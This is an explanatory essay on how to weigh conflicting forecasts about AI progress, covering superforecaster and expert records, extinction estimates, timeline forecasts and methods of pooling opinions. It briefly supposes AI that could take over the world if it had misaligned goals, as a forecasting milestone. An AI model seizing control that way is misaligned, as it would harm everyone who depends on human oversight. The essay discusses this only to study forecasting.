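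The four results weren't independent, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected over the same three years. If they amount to a single surprise, Ada should count it once, using the geometric mean of the four ratios, which is 2.8. She could also reasonably count two surprises, because the Olympiad result came later and was much harder to achieve. Multiplying the geometric mean for the three benchmarks by the Olympiad's ratio gives 9.7.

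| Separate surprises | Factor in favour of experts | If Ada started at 50% | If Ada started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.8 | 74% | 41% |
| Two | 9.7 | 91% | 71% |
| Four | 65 | 98% | 94% |

The 20% column is for someone who trusted superforecasters because of their record on other subjects. If she counts one surprise, she should still lean slightly toward them, and if she counts two, she should switch to the rival camp.

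Even these factors may be too large. Bayes' rule uses the probability of the exact score AI achieved. If the benchmark figures are instead the chances of a score at least that high, they exaggerate the difference between the groups. If the two groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the factors for the three benchmarks would fall to 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and the product of all four factors would fall from 65 to about 21.

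Evidence from other questions points the same way but is weaker. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of training by 2024 was $35 million, and Alexander mentions a leak that put GPT-4's at $63 million. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI would pass a demanding Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person, was 2060, and the experts' was 2045. Alexander, writing in 2023, thought AI was on track to pass by the 2030s.

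On the speed of AI progress, the experts have a better record than the other camp, by a margin probably closer to 3 than to 65.

### More recent forecasts

Forecasters have since had a chance to learn from these misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in an open survey with the year's results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, compared with a median forecast of 60%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

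This is much better than in 2022. But the survey looked only a year ahead, and anyone who had seen o3 already knew that progress on FrontierMath had been sudden. Forecasters who did well in these conditions may not do as well over three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round from late 2025. One question asked panelists to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

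The median expert's forecast was therefore off by almost five years on this question. A reader pointed out, though, that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get at least five of 15 right about one time in twenty, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The forecast was clearly too low, but the result is weaker evidence about the underlying abilities of AI than a jump from 14% to 33% suggests.

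The forecasts of the panel's experts and superforecasters overlap. The institute says the two groups usually predict similar progress, and that experts tend to predict more when they differ. But a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming test by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. An individual superforecaster can be more bullish about AI than most experts, so it would be a mistake to judge her by her group's average.

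The next error may not be another underestimate. Experts who correctly expected rapid change in AI also wrongly expected it in hydrogen and carbon capture. A forecaster who adds a few years' progress to every forecast to correct for past surprises will overestimate progress when it slows.

### From test scores to danger

A good record of forecasting AI benchmark results is a reason to trust a forecaster on how fast AI will improve on them. But the groups mainly disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, and their different views on the speed of progress explain only part of that disagreement.

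A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, respondents' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. The experts' odds were 9 times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still more than 6 times as high after it, so the assumption closed about a sixth of the gap in log-odds.

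McCluskey guessed that disagreement about how powerful AI will become explains about half of the dispute over its impact. He may have been thinking of systems well beyond AGI, which the survey didn't cover.

Even if Ada concludes from the benchmark results that the experts are right about AGI and the superforecasters are wrong, she still has to choose between something like 1% and 6%. The benchmark results help little with that choice, which depends on whether powerful AI would have dangerous goals and whether people could stop it.

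More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and several concern effects outside the laboratory, such as how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of the American economy is software and information services. Another asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the odds will shift toward the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, they will shift toward the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups thought a declaration unlikely.

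The extinction forecasts are even harder to test. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100 and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03. Alexander makes the same point without calculating the ratio, and adds that everyone in the tournament was clever enough to see it.

### Should superforecasters' views on AI count for almost nothing?

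After seeing the tournament's results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. In log-odds, that is between 14% and 24% of the way to the experts' 3%, a little less than the students in Yaniv's experiment moved toward a stranger's guess about history. He held back mainly because McCluskey's account made the sceptics' arguments sound like ones he had already dismissed. But his low opinion of those arguments was presumably part of why he started at 33%, so he risked counting it twice.

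One critic would update even less, and argued in an online discussion of how much to defer to superforecasters that their views on AI should prompt basically no update. He gave four good reasons to defer to someone. They may have a visibly good record in exactly the field in question. They may belong to a profession that selects strongly for being right, as mathematics does, because mathematicians can check each other's proofs. They may keep producing arguments that hold up and change your mind. Or they may be honest and much cleverer than you.

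He thinks superforecasters fail on all four. They have badly underestimated progress on benchmarks, and their success in forecasting geopolitics hasn't helped them. Forecasting tournaments select less strongly than mathematics does. The few superforecasters he had talked to about AI were sensible but didn't know much about it, and relied on points like the low base rate of extinction from new technology. He also doubts they are clever enough to deserve deference on that ground alone.

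Another participant replied that nobody has a verified record on the whole question, which depends on regulation and how quickly businesses adopt AI, as well as on what AI can do. In a field where no one can check the answers, experts' opinions lose authority too, but that doesn't mean you should give your own more weight. He accepted that the benchmark results should move people toward the experts, and asked by how much. He also thought the complaint about base rates was partly circular, since it uses the critic's own views about AI to dismiss people who disagree with those views.

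The critic answered that he accepted using base rates but disagreed about which one to use, because he thought AI was more like a new species than a normal technology. He agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss his opponents' views, but denied that this was circular. He argued that one proper reason to defer to people is that their arguments are correct, and he could judge that only by using his own views.

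His answer supports only part of what he needs to show. If superforecasters' arguments don't persuade him, he lacks one reason to defer to them. But he can't use the comparison with a new species as a reason to think they are unreliable, because that comparison is what they disagree about. It fails the test Ada applied to Ben, which was whether she could have given her reason before either of them had thought about the question. His complaint about the benchmark record easily passes that test, and the results support it.

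He might add that the superforecasters hadn't heard the arguments. That would be a legitimate reason too, since someone who lacks half the evidence has less to contribute. A former employee of a forecasting site said in the same discussion that he had usually found this to be the case. But unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain the result of the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics knew the other side's case well and still hardly changed their minds.

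Even if you have no reason to defer to a peer, you may still have reason to give her forecast some weight. Under the formula for the best weight, a peer whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with yours gets zero weight only when her typical error is five times as large as yours. For a peer like Cora, with a correlation of 0.8, an error 25% larger is enough.

On benchmarks, the superforecasters looked more like the second case. They made the same mistake as the experts, but to a greater degree, so an expert who moved toward them in 2022 would have become less accurate. The critic is right about forecasts of that kind. On extinction, one group compares AI to other technologies and the other compares it to a rival species, and no outcome has yet shown which group makes larger errors.

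## How far should a forecaster move on AI timelines?

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do nearly all office work range from 2027 to the second half of this century. Part of that spread exists because forecasters have different events in mind or attach different conditions, not because they disagree.

### Who expects what

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the earliest dates. It is best known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts much earlier.

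The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives some of the latest dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The forecast that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026 falls in between. So does that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whom Ord quotes as an example of someone with long timelines.

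TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters early that year gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By late July, Metaculus's own question list showed a forecast of October 2032.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): an AI company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
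| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, which has to pass several tests, including assembling a model car | Median of October 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median of 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
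| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median of 2045 |
| Panel's superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, on at least 90% of the tasks and at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |
| Panel's experts | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. A panelist who holds both opinions gives AGI a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 0.8 × 25% = 20% chance by 2039, the panel's lower quartile. She doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. She is also forecasting when most of her fellow panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

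Superforecasters and experts now nearly agree on this question. Their forecasts of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, given on a ten-level scale, have also moved closer. Among people who answered twice, nine months apart, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap halved.

### Different events, different conditions

A newspaper could easily print "Kokotajlo: 2028" beside "expert panel: 2050". The 2028 figure would come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Such a company could still need people to choose its experiments, run its sales team and defend it in court.

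Which of two forecasters expects the earlier date can depend on the milestone. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter claimed to be between Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, but the commenter's numbers were close to Lifland's on both milestones, a little earlier for the automated coder and a little later for TED-AI. On Metaculus, the same July list gave October 2032 for general AI and August 2028 for a "weakly general" version. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by plotting fifteen forecasters and groups on a single milestone.

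How far to move also depends on what the forecasts assume. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been unclear about this. Some of them had been forecasting how fast AI could technically develop, though their published notes implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. A forecaster who has a view about slowdowns can convert these into unconditional forecasts. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 at full speed, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule that out, the unconditional chance is 0.7 × 50% = 35%.

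These adjustments don't remove the gap between the AI Futures Project and the panel. TED-AI is harder to reach than the panel's AGI because it has to beat the top experts, not just the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures authors think it could well arrive before 2028, while the panel's numbers imply only a 20% chance of the easier milestone by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, before some important news, but most of the remaining gap is probably real disagreement.

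### One model, different inputs

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree with each other, but their disagreement is much easier to handle because they put different numbers into the same model.

The August update describes a simplified version with three inputs. The first is "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers today. The second is the uplift that would amount to an automated coder. The third is how long it takes for uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, to double. If u is today's uplift and U is the target, the wait is

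months = doubling time × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Reaching the target takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027.

The uncertainty about today's uplift matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value because a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its figures are too low, since developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The model gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and spring 2030 with 1.04, so two people who both accept it could disagree about the date because of one number that an experiment can measure.

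When a disagreement has this form, the forecasters should find the input that causes it and see whether anyone can measure it. Averaging the two dates would give a tolerable answer but leave the cause unresolved. One disputed input in the full model is how fast AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Lifland raised his value from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing results from a then-unpublished evaluation, while Kokotajlo, who was already higher, kept his at 3. That evidence closed about a fifth of the gap without either forecaster having to defer to the other.

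A forecast also depends on how far the forecaster trusts the model. Three ways of estimating the automated coder's date gave Kokotajlo nearly the same answer, so he made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody had spotted, as he had done before. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, he said 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead, the third author, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

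A reader of the August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI hadn't moved closer together over the years, even as those dates approached. One of the authors agreed that this was somewhat concerning. It is concerning because two people who share a model and an office should be able to say which input explains the gap between their medians.

### Different methods

The panel's experts and the AI Futures Project can't settle their differences this way. The panel has no shared model, and most of its members' reasons don't correspond to any input in the AI Futures model. Epoch AI found that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 also tend to expect faster gains on benchmarks, but it notes that people can hold long timelines without expecting slow benchmark progress. Someone might predict the same test scores as Kokotajlo but doubt that a system with those scores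 can do a whole job. She could then expect general AI decades later than he does, and no measurement of coding uplift would change her mind much.

A forecaster who can't tell which method is better should give some weight to each. But she should first update both forecasts on recent evidence, which since November mostly means assessing one report.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that it was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a factor that high by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model.

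A result that surprising should shorten the group's timelines but also make them trust their model less. They responded in part by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for SAR. When they also required the runs to match a slower figure for May, the median moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The methods roughly agree, but most rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself, so they could all be wrong together.

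Few people can check the estimate, either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it would help competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Several well-known people announced much shorter timelines or much greater alarm in the weeks around the report, among them Kokotajlo, Cotra and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member. Someone on the panel might be tempted to count them as several witnesses. But if they all moved because of one report, there is only one new piece of evidence, however many people read it. (Mother Jones calls this circle a small world, and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married.)

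The report also didn't persuade everyone equally. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and says many should have moved months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying about themselves. If he is right, part of November's shift came from people catching up with old evidence, and anyone who had already taken that evidence into account should have moved less.

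### Should every timeline be broad?

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, with substantial probability on dates from a few years to several decades away.

He gives two reasons. First, very capable, well-informed people still disagree. To be confident in a narrow range of years, you would have to think your epistemic peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, but he says that happens half the time. Many of them also come from other fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge. Second, the individual experts are already unsure. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to arrive, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

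The second reason hardly depends on the first. If even the man behind AI 2027 put a 10% chance on dates beyond 2050, nobody else had much excuse for a narrow forecast. But by November he and his colleagues had changed their forecasts, so the case for a wide forecast now depends more on the argument from peers.

"Half the time" is what you would expect of two equally reliable people, so the premise depends on whether the two camps are equally reliable, and on the speed of AI progress they aren't. The benchmark results from the 2022 tournament favoured the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of at least two or three. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same order in forecasts from the past 18 months: superforecasters were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He concludes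 that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Todd already had shorter timelines than most and chose which forecasts to review, though he judges his own harshly. He had predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath problems would be 32% by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Maths scores, programming scores and revenue also all rose because of the same run of better models, so his examples add less to the tournament results than the same number of independent examples would.

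These results cover only one to three years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that skill at near-term forecasting may not carry over to distant and radically new events. That doubt applies as much to anyone who forecast benchmarks well for a year as to superforecasters. So Ord's premise is too strong for the next few years of laboratory progress, and nobody has tested it for the later progress needed to reach transformative AI.

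That doesn't undermine his conclusion, which requires much less than equal weights. Someone who trusts the fast camp three times as much as the slow one still has to give the slow camp a quarter of her weight, which is enough to put a long tail on almost any forecast. To justify a narrow range, she would need weights closer to 65 to 1.

One commenter on the essay accepted the broad distribution but said that deferring to other experts barely changed his own. He gave 25% to the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Deferring made his distribution a bit wider and his median somewhat later, but it also raised his probability for very early dates, because some of the people he respects expect automation sooner than he does. He thought most people should concentrate on short timelines anyway, mainly because their work would make more difference if AI arrived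 soon. That argument is about where to spend effort, and it can be right whatever the correct distribution is.

Other commenters objected to Ord's milestone. His examples of a transformed world include AI that could take over if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader thought AI capable of taking over might come years after the other two. Another replied that AI that had done the other two would be speeding up research so much that the ability to take over would follow quickly, and the first reader became less sure. Ord accepted that the milestones could arrive at different times, but said he didn't know of a precise definition that would serve his purpose. With a measurable one, such as replacing 99% of remote jobs, people can still argue about the last 1%, and you still have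 to work out how it relates to the deadline you care about.

Ord's reply is reasonable for someone choosing a career, but it is more of a problem for someone combining forecasts. If one person dates the doubling of progress to 2032 and another dates the power to take over to 2045, mixing the two gives a broad distribution, but part of that breadth comes from the different definitions and not from uncertainty about the future. A forecaster should settle on one milestone before combining the forecasts.

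### How to combine two timelines

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, give unconditional probabilities for the same milestone. A gives it a 50% chance by the end of 2030, 70% by 2035 and 85% by 2050. B gives it 10%, 25% and 55% for the same dates. A's forecast is closer to the AI Futures Project's, and B's is closer to the panel's, though still earlier than that of the panel's median expert.

To mix their distributions, take the weighted average of their probabilities for each date.

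| Weight on A : weight on B | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| 65 : 1 | 49.4% | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| 3 : 1 | 40% | 58.8% | 77.5% |
| 1 : 1 | 30% | 47.5% | 70% |
| B alone | 10% | 25% | 55% |

If B regards A as an equal, she should raise her probability for 2030 from 10% to 30%. If she thinks the benchmark results make A's way of thinking three times as credible as her own, she should go to 40%. Treating each of those results as separate evidence would give a factor of 65 and take her to about 49%, in effect adopting A's view. A should also move, from 50% down to 30% if A treats B as an equal, and to 40% even at 3 to 1 in A's favor.

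The weights can change as evidence comes in. If the milestone hasn't been reached by the end of 2030, an outcome A thought 50% likely and B thought 90% likely, equal weights become 36% on A and 64% on B. The combined forecast then gives a 25% chance of reaching it in the following five years, compared with 40% from A alone and 17% from B alone.

Many people would rather average the medians. A's median is 2030 and B's is mid-2047, so the average is about 2039, close to the equal mixture's median of about 2037. But the two methods differ widely on the near future. The mixture gives a 30% chance by 2030, while averaging the forecasters' dates at every percentile gives about 18%. These figures assume that each forecaster's probability is spread evenly between the dates given, starting from the end of 2026. A planner who averaged dates would prepare much less for the early case, which A thinks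 is as likely as not.

The difference is larger when both forecasters are confident. Suppose their forecasts are bell curves, one centered on 2030 and the other on 2050, each with a standard deviation of three years. Averaging their medians gives 2040, but each forecaster puts only about a 1% chance on the milestone falling between 2037 and 2043. The mixture of their forecasts, which has one hump around 2030 and another around 2050, also gives that range about a 1% chance.

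Geometric pooling multiplies the two curves together, takes the square root at each date and rescales the result to add up to 100%. For these two forecasters, that gives a single bell curve centred on 2040 with the same width of three years, and a 68% chance of arrival between 2037 and 2043. Geometric pooling favours dates that both forecasters find plausible or, when there are none, dates that neither finds extremely implausible.

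For A and B, whose forecasts are both broad, the choice barely matters. Dividing the future into four periods and pooling geometrically gives 26%, 46% and 70%, close to the equal mixture. (The answers depend slightly on how you divide up the future. Pooling the single question "by 2050 or not?" gives 72%. Mixing doesn't have this problem.)

A forecaster should mix the AI Futures Project's forecast with the panel's, because one of the two methods may be roughly right and nobody knows which. If AI is about to automate AI research, the milestone will come soon. If it runs into obstacles that benchmarks don't measure, the milestone will come much later. Neither possibility makes 2040 especially likely just because it is halfway between the two forecasts. The AI Futures Project also uses a weighted mixture to combine its three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive.

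Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about the size of an input. In April, one thought the length of task that AI can complete was doubling every four months, and the other thought every four and a half. The truth may well be in between, so it makes sense to average their estimates of the doubling time and to forecast a date between theirs.

The choice of rule matters most for forecasts about the next year or so, where the camps are furthest apart. Suppose a panelist would have put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 2%, compared with the 35% from the earlier conversion. The 2% is a guess, because the panel's published quartiles don't go that low. Averaging the two equally gives 18.5%, and giving the 35% three times the weight gives 27%. Averaging the log-odds gives less than 10%. If the panelist thinks the AI Futures method has a real chance of being right, she should move most of the way to one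 in five, even if she finds the forecast itself hard to believe. If she thinks AI Futures read the same evidence as she did and exaggerated it, she could reasonably stop at about one in ten.

### One opinion that looks like many

All this assumes that A's and B's numbers are their own. If they aren't, pooling counts some opinions twice.

Suppose one prominent forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030, and five of her colleagues would each say 20% after studying the evidence alone. The plain average of the six opinions is 25%. But each colleague respects her and moves halfway to her number before publishing, so the public sees one forecast of 50% and five of 35%, which average 37.5%. Her opinion now has 58% of the weight in that average, instead of the one-sixth it would have if her colleagues had published their own estimates.

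Now suppose they all update again the next quarter. Nobody has learned anything new, but each colleague sees that she is still at 50% and again moves halfway, to 42.5%. A quarter later they are at about 46%. An outsider would see six experts who had studied the question and nearly agreed, even though five of them would have said 20% if asked for their own opinion. In this deference cascade, each move was small and looked humble, but the colleagues made the mistake of counting the same opinion again each time.

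Forecasters can prevent it by publishing both their independent view, which others can pool, and the all-things-considered view they would use for a bet or a decision. Someone who publishes only the all-things-considered view could at least say whom she deferred to and how much. If she says she reached 35% by giving half her weight to a source at 50%, readers can work out that her independent view was 20%.

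The commenter who gave 50% within five years follows a version of this rule. He usually states probabilities close to the ones he had before deferring to others, because he wants to avoid cascades. He admits he can't fully separate his own view from other people's, since he formed it partly by talking to a wide range of people.

AI Futures publishes its model's output and then lists the adjustments each forecaster makes to reach an all-things-considered forecast. That is better than most people do, but deference can enter earlier, through the model's inputs. In August, Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, although surveys of Anthropic's staff implied three and a half months after a correction for one unusually strong model. One reason he gave was that he was partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher, who both thought the doubling time was longer. With his other inputs,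 the difference changes the model's date by about six months. Kokotajlo's model output therefore already includes some of Lifland's judgement, and a reader who averages the two men's dates gives Lifland more than half the weight.

Telling forecasters to ignore one another would go too far. Kokotajlo had good reason to listen to Lifland, and his final forecast is probably better for it. He also said in writing that he had listened, so others can correct for Lifland's influence.

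### Does deferring stop people thinking?

An essay on a forum for effective altruists describes where too much deference can lead. Its author had reasoned that people like Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter and better informed, and had spent thousands more hours on AI timelines. The author saw no obvious way to choose between them and so considered, only half joking, assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around the forecast of whoever came up.

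Rolling the die is a bad way to form beliefs. Suppose the right probability is 30%, the equal mixture of A's 50% and B's 10%. Saying 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), while rolling the die to choose between A's and B's forecasts has an expected score of 0.25. Over many rolls the number you adopt would average 30%, but each time it would be 20 points off.

The essay's author gave up the idea for other reasons. Someone who defers blindly can't respond to new evidence until the person she follows has responded to it. She also still has to use her own judgement, because choosing between superforecasters, company leaders and the Metaculus average means assuming something about what makes a person reliable. If everyone defers, the averages they defer to become worthless. And people need to understand why experts believe what they do in order to do useful work on AI, which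 they can't learn by copying a median.

These are good reasons to form an independent view, but they don't show that anyone should act on that view alone. A researcher can spend a year on the hypothesis that research taste will hold AI back, because somebody ought to examine it and she finds it promising, while betting at odds much closer to everyone else's than her own view would suggest.

A field benefits when its members work from different assumptions, so the die is less silly for choosing projects than for choosing beliefs. If ten researchers all adopt the same mixture and prepare for the same middling date, nobody prepares for an early or late arrival. Ord makes a related point in defending projects that take many years, such as books and new research fields. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so a book that takes five years is still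 likely to come out in time.

A reader discussing the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts raised a similar point. He said he would rather see a forecasting group keep a variety of viewpoints than feel any pressure to conform, at least until one member clearly outperformed the others on resolved forecasts. He accepted that a group trying to persuade the public might need a single message.

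### What to believe and what to argue

AI 2027 shows how a single message can mislead. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing and 2028 by the time they published. Lifland's was 2031. A reader of Ord's essay found it slightly disingenuous to build the scenario around a year that the authors thought was probably too early. One of the authors replied that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view alone. He thought a scenario could fairly describe the single most likely year, as long as that year wasn't far out in the tail and the authors were open about the choice.

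They were open about it, but many people still took the title as a prediction. Ord expected some of them to call the authors discredited if 2027 passed quietly. He says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

An advocate can have good reasons to argue for her independent view. If Lifland had talked only about a compromise between his dates and Kokotajlo's, nobody could have tested either man's reasoning. A warning about an early date can also be worth giving even when the date is less likely than not. But the argument misleads listeners if they take it for an all-things-considered forecast and include it in their own averages. She can prevent that by adding a sentence such as "My own model gives 2028, but after allowing for people who disagree I would bet on 2033."

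Some public arguments about timelines don't need to be resolved, because both sides are right. An equal-weight mixture of A's and B's forecasts puts 30% on arrival by 2030 and 40% on the twenty years after that. Given those odds, one speaker can warn that there is nearly a one in three chance of transformed lives within about four years, another can say that it will more likely take longer, and both will be telling the truth. Ord suspects that much of the dispute between short and long timelines is of this kind. For a general audience, he suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.
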